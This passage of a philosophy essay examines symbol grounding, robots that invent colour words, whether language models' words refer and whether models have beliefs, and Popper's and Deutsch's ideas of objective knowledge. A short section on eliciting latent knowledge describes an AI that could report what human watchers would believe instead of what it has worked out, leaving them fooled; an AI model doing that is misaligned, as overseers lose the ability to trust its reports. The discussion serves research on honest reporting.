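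Taddeo and Floridi apply the test to Harnad's scheme by imagining PERC, a machine with a camera and neural networks. They ask how it could arrive at the category "four-legged animal". If a trainer chooses the examples and corrects the network's answers, the category comes from the trainer. They argue that a network that finds patterns without correction still needs built-in biases about what to look for, and that somebody has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. They conclude that the meaning comes from outside the machine in both cases.

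The objection about the trainer resembles the objection that the teacher in Dretske's story of a child learning about birds already needed the concept of a bird. It is a good objection to explanations of how meaning first arose, but it doesn't show that a trained system has no meanings of its own now. Children learn "horse" from people who already know the word, and we don't conclude that the children's meaning is only borrowed. Taddeo and Floridi reply that we can assume children have a natural capacity for language, whereas in a robot that capacity is what needs explaining. But if evolution gave children this capacity, they don't start from nothing either.

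The argument about checking is weaker. If a network has grouped the horses together, it has done so whether or not an engineer looks at the result. Built-in biases are a more serious worry, but a tendency to respond more to edges than to blank surfaces looks more like the perceptual equipment that the third part of the test allows than like a meaning.

### Robots that make up their own words

Steels accepts much of this criticism. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its designers had worked out for it what "big" and "pyramid" meant. Later robots learned such words from examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels therefore designed experiments in which robots make up their own categories and words.

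One of these is a guessing game about colours. Two robots with cameras walk up to a table of coloured samples, and one, chosen at random, becomes the speaker. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it but none of the others. At first it has no categories, so it creates one by storing a typical colour, called a prototype, with a region of similar colours around it. It then names the category with a string of random syllables, such as "wabado".

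The hearer doesn't know this word, so the game fails, but feedback afterwards lets it guess what the word was for. The next time it hears "wabado", it points to the sample that fits its own version of the category. The game succeeds if the speaker picked the same sample.

After a success, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. Successful words therefore get used more often, which makes them more likely to succeed again. The robots' categories become more alike in a similar way.

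Steels reports that this process led to a shared vocabulary and almost total success in a population of 20 agents. Pointing at random among four samples would succeed only a quarter of the time. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking to each other also learned to do so, but their categories varied much more. The categories depend on the surroundings too, so if all the samples are shades of blue, the robots develop fine distinctions among blues.

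Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, describes a similar experiment with two LEGO robots and four lights placed at different heights. Each robot had four light sensors, each at the height of one light, and turned on the spot to scan its surroundings. For each light it detected, the robot took each sensor's highest reading and divided it by the largest of the four. Readings of 200, 50, 20 and 10, for example, become 1, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. If the robot is farther away and all four readings halve, the results stay the same, so it can recognize the light from different distances. The robots started with no categories or names and built up both through guessing games. Vogt concluded that they had solved the symbol grounding problem in this setting.

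But the lights were easy to tell apart because Vogt had put a sensor at the height of each one. The feedback about whether the robots had named the same light also relied on this arrangement. So although the robots made up their own words, Vogt had largely decided which differences they would notice.

Taddeo and Floridi don't discuss the colour game, but they review later work by Vogt that uses the same kind of guessing game. They argue that the game only shows how robots can come to share symbols that already have a meaning. If the symbols have none, adding a second robot helps no more than giving the Chinese-Chinese dictionary to a second learner. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the learners have only words, whereas the robots also have sensors. A stronger objection would be that the programmers supplied the aim of the game and the rules for scoring it. Müller raises this with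 Steels, asking "'success' to whom?"

Harnad makes a different complaint in *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on a fuller study of the colour game by Steels and Tony Belpaeme. He says their simulations have the right components but put them together wrongly. He thinks that colours are unlike most categories and that there is more to language than naming. In his view, language evolved because it lets people learn new categories by instruction, as when somebody tells us that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and not so that people looking at the same objects could tell each other which one they had in mind. The colour game includes no such instruction, since each message is a single name for something both robots can see.

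### Can a system without goals acquire meaning?

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that no experiment of this kind could succeed if the system is purely syntactic. Suppose the mind is a digital computer. If its symbols have meaning from the start, a newborn child already has meaningful symbols, and computation hasn't explained where their meaning came from. If its symbols are meaningless at first, it has to acquire meaning without using any beliefs, desires or attention, because these are already about things. Müller thinks this is impossible.

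Müller's reason is that causal links don't settle what a symbol refers to. A person's use of the word "gold" has causal connections with the metal, but also with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Somebody who points at a cat might be pointing at the cat, its colour or a flea. According to Müller, the person's intention determines which one is meant, and a purely syntactic system has no intentions. Even Searle in his room has more than such a system, because he knows that Chinese is a language and might want to learn it. Müller suggests that desire is what the system lacks, and that desire isn't computational.

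He is right that causal links alone don't settle what a word refers to, but something other than an intention could also narrow the options. Suppose a robot in the colour game links "wabado" to one sample instead of to its colour. When the experimenters change the samples, the word stops working and the scoring weakens the link, without the robot having to intend anything.

Taddeo and Floridi describe a similar test for Kismet, a robot head at MIT whose trainer taught it to say "green" to ask for a green object. They argue that if we showed Kismet several green things, it would pick out only the one it already knew. "Green" would then be that object's name, much as a black dog might be called Blackie. Tests like this can rule out some interpretations but not all.

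In his 2015 paper, Müller also criticizes Taddeo and Floridi's condition. A meaningful symbol can be used rightly or wrongly, and he argues that this requires a system with goals. But Taddeo and Floridi reject systems whose goals are built in or come from outside, which seems to leave no source for goals. Müller concludes that no system could meet the condition, including their own. That system, proposed in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), is a robot whose symbols get their first meanings from the internal states that accompany its actions, whatever the actions are for. Müller replies that if such a robot has no goals, it is no different from a sunflower turning towards the sun, which is not thought to mean anything by turning.

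In the same paper, Müller says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no meanings. This seems to weaken his earlier argument. If a system can have goals before any of its states mean anything, the process that gives its symbols a meaning could use those goals. Müller could answer that a plant's goal isn't a desire, since the plant has no thought of what it is growing towards. But he would then have to show that only a desire could link a symbol to one thing rather than another.

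### Reference, understanding and experience

Müller thinks that people have used the name "symbol grounding" for at least five problems:

- getting grounded symbols before any thinking can start, if thinking is computation over symbols
- getting meaning in a system that has no goals
- finding the settings that make a machine link words to the right kinds of object
- explaining how a species could develop meaning
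- building a system with meaning out of a computer, sensors and motors

Müller thinks only the last two can be solved, though not by philosophers. He also distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one, as Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which for Müller includes the experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy problem.

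People disagree partly because they expect grounding to provide three different things. Reference is the link between a symbol and what it stands for. Understanding is the ability to use the symbol with other symbols, for instance to draw conclusions or explain something. Experience is what it feels like to understand or mean something, if it feels like anything.

The robots in the colour game can reasonably be said to use words that refer, since "wabado" reliably leads the hearer to samples of a certain colour. They show very little understanding, because nothing in the game requires them to work out, say, that painting a thing would change what it is called. The game gives no evidence about whether the robots have experiences, since their scores would be the same either way.

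Harnad (2003), in an encyclopedia article also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, separates reference from meaning. At the time, "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" referred to the same man but differed in meaning, because they picked him out in different ways. Harnad holds that a symbol needs grounding to have a meaning the way words in our heads do, but that grounding may not be enough. A robot could live among us for a lifetime, talk and act just as we do, and still have no experience. He thinks such a robot wouldn't mean anything by its words, and that we could never find out.

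This conclusion depends on making experience part of meaning. Someone who thinks reference and understanding are enough would say that the robot means what it says, even if it feels nothing. Lerchner, like Harnad, holds that no program can supply experience. On that view, a robot's symbols might refer to horses without the robot feeling anything. If felt meaning is separate from reference, its absence doesn't show that the symbols fail to refer.

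### Does a grounded robot still need an interpreter?

For Harnad, the main difference between a word on a page and a word in a grounded system is that the word on the page connects with its object only through somebody's mind. A grounded word's connection must not depend only on outside interpreters. The colour robots seem to meet this requirement, since "wabado" would still lead the robot that heard it to the right sample if everyone left the laboratory.

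Taddeo and Floridi agree with Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater that any meaning we find in a neural network is parasitic on our interpretation of it. They also cite the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that signs have meaning only for an interpreter, and say that we can't just assume a robot is one. Kennington explains that Peirce distinguished the interpreter from the "interpretant", the representation in the interpreter's head. A robot's colour category could serve as the interpretant, but that leaves open whether the robot is an interpreter.

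The hearer is a better candidate than the motor that shuts a door whenever current flows, because its response to "wabado" depends on which samples are on the table, and it changes its use of the word after pointing to the wrong one. A critic could say that these mistakes matter only to the programmer, just as a wrong count of sheep matters only to the farmer. But this objection concerns whose standard the hearer is meeting, and the link between the word and the colour would exist even if nobody cared about it.

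Engineers could also make the robots' power supply depend on understanding a word. Suppose the robots had to find their charging stations by colour, and one that misunderstood "wabado" ran out of power. Its information about the word would then affect how long it kept running, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information by this kind of effect. The engineers would still have chosen the colours and built the batteries, but the robot could run out of power without anyone there to interpret its mistake.

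## Do language models know things, or do they only store information?

Unlike the robots in the colour game, which had sensors but only a few words, a language model trained on text has an enormous vocabulary but no contact with the things its words refer to, such as colours and horses.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model works. The model splits a prompt such as "New Orleans is in" into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes the vectors, partly by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the last vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability here and "banana" a low one.

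In training, the model predicts the next token in many passages of text. Each time, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control its layers, to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model, usually by having people rate its answers and adjusting the parameters towards the answers people prefer.

A language model stores information about the world. Its parameters depend on its training text, which depends on the world, so anyone can retrieve facts from it, such as the location of New Orleans. An encyclopedia stores information too, but it doesn't know anything. Unlike an encyclopedia, current models can apply the information they store to new problems and write programs that rely on it.

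### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against such models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself.

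Bender and Koller define the form of language as its observable part, such as marks or sounds, and its meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that the octopus in their thought experiment couldn't learn meaning because it has had access only to form, and that it would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as a coconut catapult.

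This prediction has not held for language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that models already gave plausible answers to questions of this kind, and today's models handle far harder ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. In this version, the replies are as useful as a person's would have been, but they still seem to mean something only because a castaway reads them.

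The revised story is harder to refute because no answer the octopus gives could count against it. For the same reason, a model's mistakes can't support it. The argument now depends on whether learning from form alone can connect words with things.

### Can a model borrow the reference of its words?

People often use words for things they have never encountered. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that some ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anybody. They also imagine that Luke, who has just read this sentence in a very short article and knows nothing else about Peano, texts it to you. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved this.

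Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what makes the name "Peano" refer to Peano when Luke uses it. According to externalists such as Putnam and Saul Kripke, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. In a similar example of Putnam's, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says "This is a beech." The statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this speaker uses it.

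Suppose a language model learns from the same article as Luke and produces the same sentence. The words in its training text had a history of use, unlike the shapes in the ants' trail. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community of people who use the name. They don't claim to have proved that it does.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this conclusion on the grounds that someone can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him. Luke's example therefore shows that reference doesn't require much knowledge, but it doesn't show that reference is possible without an intention. This seems right, so the externalist needs some other reason to count the model as a speaker. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related difficulty. A word's history may connect the model's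 output with earlier human uses, but this doesn't fully describe how the model inherits their reference.

Even if the externalists are right, a speaker needs very little in order to refer to something. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, though the photocopier has no beliefs about him. The comparison isn't exact, because a photocopier only reproduces sentences that somebody meant, while a model composes new ones. But Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers, and their argument is about what the output means, not whether the model believes it.

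### From words to vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states inside a model are about anything. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's problem about symbols, and distinguish five relations that people have called "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with a thing in the world, such as the word "dog" with dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with stored sights, sounds or movements.
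- Relational grounding connects it with other words, as "bachelor" is connected with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word with a store of facts, such as a medical database.

Only referential grounding goes beyond representations to the world, so they think it is the kind that matters here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

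Training a model on camera footage does not necessarily give it more direct contact with the world than training it on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. Engineers fit millions of people with it and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would have learned about footballs from records of other people's contact with them, as a text model does.

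According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and the system's history selected it because it carries that information. Text can supply the information, since the people who wrote it were describing the world. Most people, like language models, have learned about enriched uranium only from others.

Fine-tuning can supply the history that teleosemantics requires, with training in place of natural selection. When people rate answers partly for factual accuracy, training strengthens states that lead to true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts, and that they misrepresent when they fail to do so.

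But people can reward only what they take to be true. Where raters share a mistake, training reinforces it, so the function of the model's states might be to track the truth or to track what raters accept. A similar problem arises over whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". The model's states may still be about something, but it is uncertain what.

Another worry, an old one, is whose success counts. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their final version, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune a heating system's controller until it performs well. In both cases, a human judges the performance. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. If so, saying that their states refer would explain nothing about what they do.

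Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply to this by citing networks that play board games. The rules of a game, not anyone's ratings, determine which moves are legal, and a network may predict the moves better if some of its states track the pieces. They caution that having states with content doesn't imply having a mind, and they don't claim that models know what their words mean.

### What text leaves out

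Even if models don't need cameras to refer to things, cameras may still affect how closely their concepts resemble ours. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, which people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales had no direct link to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, such as by smelling a flower, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of different parts of the body.

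The researchers gave four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, much the same instructions as the human raters. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another:

| Type of scale | Comparisons in which the model showed no sign of agreeing less |
|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

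GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. It was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. This suggests that the images helped, but the two models differed in other ways too, and their developer has published few details about them. All four models are also old now.

The study compared ratings, not internal states, so it doesn't show how the models represent flowers. It also has little bearing on whether they know anything about flowers. A person born without a sense of smell might give the smell of a rose unusual ratings but still know that roses are fragrant.

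### A board inside a network

Researchers also examine a model's internal states to find out what it represents. The best-known early example used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small network on about 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or a view of the board. Yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions.

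Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate program that reads some of the network's internal activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. It got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with roughly a quarter when they trained it on the activity of a network with random parameters.

By itself, this shows only that the network stores information about the board. Researchers train a probe to find a pattern, and it may find one that the network's later layers don't use, just as Flint's computer doesn't use the traces of light in its metal case.

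To test whether the network used the board state, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, though they should have stayed the same if it ignored this state. Measured against the altered board, the network made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't simply have memorized what followed in similar games.

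Li's team wrongly concluded that the network represented the board in a complicated way, because a simpler, linear probe did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) later showed that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white. Linear probes trained to detect this worked very well. So a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing either.

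Researchers have since altered states in full-scale language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They broke down the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to occur with one topic, and found features for Texas in the steps between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople".

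Replacing the features for Texas changed the model's answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't only store these features but uses them to look up the capital of whatever place they represent. It doesn't show that the model does everything this way. Some of the activity also ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

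### When is an internal state a belief?

A language model's internal state can represent Texas without being a belief about it. A believer takes something to be true, and the belief guides what the believer does. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but people still came to track the truth because doing so was useful. Predicting text might likewise lead a model to track the truth.

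They propose four standards that a state should meet, each to some degree, before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy. The state should mark true sentences as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it shouldn't change its verdict when we rephrase a sentence.
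- Uniformity. Truth should look the same inside the model whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or plants.
- Use. The model should rely on the state in deciding what to write.

A probe can accurately separate true sentences from false ones without detecting a language model's beliefs. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. The probes did well, but none of the sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, which showed that the probes had been detecting something other than truth.

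Coherence isn't enough either, because many properties besides truth are coherent. We can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be even or odd, so a model should mark exactly one of those claims as true. But the model might be recording whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and the results would look much the same on most of the sentences we could test.

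The evidence is mixed on whether language models encode truth in a uniform way. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seemed to encode it differently for statements such as "Paris is in France" and for their negations. They also tested whether models use this information, by altering the state that seemed to encode truth and checking whether the model then misclassified the sentence.

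Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. Suppose we change the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then say it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the state works as a belief, the model should recommend the newspaper, because a belief ought to affect what someone does about the rain as well as what they say about umbrellas.

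The Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but it represents only one small board, so the question of uniformity barely arises. The Dallas experiment is good evidence of use, but it doesn't test whether the model marks "Dallas is in Texas" as true. The model could presumably use the same features to write a story set in a fictional Texas.

A model can also perform well without being coherent. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a network on the turns of New York taxi journeys. It nearly always gave valid directions, so it would have seemed to a passenger to know its way around Manhattan, but the map they reconstructed from its output contained streets that couldn't exist. When they closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, its directions were valid only about two thirds of the time.

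The four standards are partly practical. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity makes beliefs easier for researchers to find, and that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. We also say that people have beliefs, though we haven't found a uniform mark of truth in their brains. So a model may have beliefs even if it fails on uniformity, but if it fails badly on use, it probably doesn't have the belief in question.

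### Latent knowledge

Even if a model has a state that tracks whether something is true, its answers may not reveal it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video, the AI may have had to work out that this would happen, but the people watching will see only what looks like the diamond.

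Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its calculations but that doesn't appear in its output. The report uses "know" informally and doesn't try to settle whether such a system has a mind. Its practical problem is how to train the AI to tell us whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method, asking many questions to which we know the answers and rewarding correct replies, would reward two strategies equally. The AI could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the video would believe and report that. The strategies give different answers only when people are fooled, and in those cases we can't tell which answer to reward.

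This is the accuracy problem again, with more at stake. A probe that has learned "what people believe" instead of "what is true" will pass every test that people can grade. The thought experiment shows that we can't infer from a model's answers alone what it has worked out, though it doesn't show that any existing model knows more than its answers reveal.

### Do models know what they don't know?

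Someone who knows the capital of Texas can usually also say when they don't know a capital. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something like this by asking models factual questions and letting them decline. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

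For every hundred questions that each model can't answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give a wrong answer to 59 and Gemini 4 Argon to only four. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two strongest models available, so a model can store a lot of information and still often guess when it lacks the answer.

The rate doesn't measure self-knowledge directly. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, even though it could have answered some of them. A model may also guess despite having information that its answer is unreliable. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or none, guessing raises the average score even with a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing is better than declining only if p is above one half. Adam Kalai and colleagues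 argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers have mostly trained and graded models in the way that rewards guessing.

Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar names. They made up a name, Michael Batkin, and asked the model which sport he plays. It answered that it couldn't tell. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names switched them off. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

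This is better evidence than the answers alone, because it shows that a state separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones affects whether the model answers. But the model can recognize a name without having the answer. For example, it recognized a real AI researcher's name and then credited him with somebody else's paper. People make this mistake too, though they may be better at noticing when they know only a name.

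A different test concerns the words "know" and "believe". Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, put 13,000 questions to 24 models. In some, a user says something like "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, although the capital is Canberra. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

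The newest models in the study were 95% accurate when a third person held the false belief, but only about 63% accurate when the user did. This suggests that they could tell belief from fact but tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

This study is evidence about how well models handle the words "know" and "believe", and about whether a doctor or lawyer should rely on them to do so. It doesn't show that models have no knowledge, even though they confuse knowledge with belief, because the questions are about the user's beliefs, not the model's. A young child may know where the biscuits are without being able to explain how knowing differs from believing. Equally, a model could give perfect answers about who believes what and have no beliefs itself.

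### When a right answer isn't luck

If there turned out to be a real Michael Batkin who plays chess, the model's answer would be true, but only by luck. The model wouldn't know it, just as the guard with the jammed sensor doesn't know that the door is open.

The answer "Austin", by contrast, depends on the features for Texas, and what the model does with them depends on text by people who knew the capital. If Texas had moved its capital to Houston fifty years ago, the training text would have been different, and the model would presumably have answered "Houston". Dretske wanted this kind of link between knowledge and the world. The text contains errors, so it doesn't meet his requirement of certainty, but neither do the books from which people learn capitals.

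Models also do better than a circuit board at the "how come?" questions that Floridi requires a knower to answer. A current model can explain that Dallas is in Texas and say how Austin became the capital. Its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite work showing how easy it is to produce convincing justifications that don't. This may not matter for Floridi, because he asks for an account of the fact, not of the knower's reasoning.

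The evidence from replacing features supports the limited claim that some of a model's answers are true because the model uses stored information about their subjects. Whether that amounts to knowledge depends on whether the states involved are beliefs. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, further experiments could answer this. If a belief also has to belong to a conscious mind, these experiments can't answer the question, because replacing Texas with California would change the answer to "Sacramento" whether or not the model experienced anything.

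## Can there be knowledge without a knower?

It would matter less whether language models have beliefs if knowledge could exist without anybody believing it. Karl Popper argued that it can in an essay called "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject" (1968), and defended the same view ten years later in a lecture, *Three Worlds* (1978). He divides what exists into three "worlds":

- World 1 contains physical things, such as stones, animals and radiation.
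- World 2 contains mental states, such as pains, thoughts and decisions.
- World 3 contains the products of the human mind, such as languages, theories, symphonies and plans.

In Popper's scheme, a printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to world 1, a reader's enjoyment of it to world 2, and the play itself to world 3. He says subjective knowledge consists of people's expectations and thought processes, while objective knowledge consists of the contents of theories, which a translator tries to preserve.

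In the 1968 essay, Popper imagines a computer that prints books of logarithms to perhaps fifty decimal places. Such tables let people multiply by adding. The logarithms of 2 and 3, for example, are 0.30103 and 0.47712, which add up to 0.77815, the logarithm of 6. The books go to libraries but are so cumbersome that nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that even those figures contain objective knowledge.

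He also compared two disasters. In the first, described in TheCollector's *What Are Karl Popper’s Three Worlds?*, we lose all our machines and tools and forget everything we knew, but the libraries and our ability to learn from them survive. Civilization could recover after much hardship. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery would take thousands of years.

The comparison shows that books can preserve something that no living person has in mind. But in the first disaster, people can still learn from the books. If the libraries survived and nobody could ever learn to read them, people would be no better off than if the books had burned. The rongorongo tablets are a similar case, since they survive but nobody can read them now.

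Popper has a better argument in the lecture. A theory can have consequences that nobody has thought of, so its content can't be just an aspect of the thoughts of the people who hold it. Special relativity, for example, had consequences that Einstein hadn't thought of when he worked it out in 1905, and it may have some that nobody will ever think of. Popper supposes that Einstein was surprised to find, shortly after his first paper, that E = mc² followed from it.

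This is a good reason to distinguish theories from thoughts, but not to call every theory knowledge. Popper's examples of world 3 objects include both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which contradict each other, so at least one of them is false. Popper accepted this because he regarded all scientific theories as conjectures. So what he called objective knowledge doesn't have to be true, unlike knowledge that something is so.

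### Information that preserves itself

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) restates Popper's idea in physical terms. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and remains able to cause it again, as a catalyst does. Suppose the Athenians preserve the ship of Theseus for centuries by replacing each plank that rots. The planks, the blueprint's scroll and the Athenians all eventually perish. The information in the blueprint lasts, together with the ideas that lead each generation to continue the repairs. Deutsch therefore treats this information as the constructor. He defines knowledge as information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain embodied.

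Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, explains why complicated things depend on such information if the laws of physics don't already contain their designs. Her example is a car factory:

1. Raw materials don't turn into cars by themselves, so the factory has to follow a recipe. The steps must be simple enough for machinery that isn't specific to cars.
2. Everything in the factory wears out, including the physical copy of the recipe. Something must copy the recipe first, one unit at a time, without needing to know about cars.
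3. Copying introduces errors, which build up unless something corrects them. This requires units with separate values, like letters. If a unit could take any value in a continuous range, a slightly altered one would be just another possible unit, and there would be no way to recognize the error.

A gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, meets Deutsch's definition. In a living animal, enzymes copy the gene and other parts of the cell use it to build the protein, without needing to believe that haemoglobin carries oxygen. Animals with a working version tend to survive and pass it on, so the working sequence persists despite mutations. The same DNA would decay on a dry rock, which is why the definition mentions a suitable environment.

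The design of a barbed fish-hook persists in a similar way. A barb stops fish from slipping off, so people copy hooks that have one and stop making hooks that don't. They may not know why the barb works, and might even think it keeps away evil spirits. The design persists anyway, because of what the shape does to fish. Unlike the gene, though, the hook has minds in its environment, since people copy it only if they want fish and can recognize a hook that catches them.

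Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, say that their theory of knowledge is still under development. They propose exposing organisms or artificial systems to disturbances such as heat or radiation and measuring how quickly each one deteriorates. They predict that those that last longer in harsh conditions contain more knowledge.

One of their suggested measures of knowledge is the capacity to correct errors. Correcting errors is a way of not deteriorating, so the prediction is almost certain to succeed on this measure. Another measure, the amount of information needed to reproduce a system's maintenance processes, would test the prediction better. Even then, a positive result would show that this kind of information helps things last, not that it is knowledge in the ordinary sense.

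### Chain letters and parasites

False information can also preserve itself. A chain letter that promises luck to everyone who copies it and misfortune to everyone who doesn't may circulate for decades, although neither claim is true. Deutsch could reply that the letter contains knowledge of how to get people to copy it, but none about luck. That seems right, but it implies that the knowledge in a text may be unrelated to its content.

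Deutsch also says that knowledge survives criticism and testing, whereas a chain letter survives only if its readers don't think hard about it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he treats ideas that spread by disabling people's critical faculties as a separate class. Surviving criticism helps to separate good theories from superstitions, but it can't be a requirement for all knowledge, because nobody criticizes the knowledge in genes.

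Parasites are less of a problem. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass and hold on with its jaws, so that a grazing sheep is likely to swallow it. The fluke's genes persist because of what they do to ants and sheep. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, which concerns what keeps a system going, these genes serve the fluke and harm the ant. Deutsch's definition doesn't require knowledge to benefit anyone else, and neither does the ordinary concept, since a burglar may know a lot about locks. But the genes seem to contain know-how, which can work or fail, and it is hard to say what would make it true.

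### Books that nobody can read

In the 1968 essay, Popper says that a book belongs to the third world only if somebody could in principle understand it, though nobody ever has to. So he didn't think that all marks on paper contain knowledge. A text might be intelligible even if nobody ever understands it, just as sugar is soluble even if it never touches water.

However, people can impose a reading on almost any short text, as Garlapati did by finding Japanese in an Indus seal. Popper must therefore require that a text could be understood correctly. The correct reading of a rongorongo tablet presumably depends on how the carvers and their community used the signs. So the possibility of being understood does depend on interpreters, although they may all be dead.

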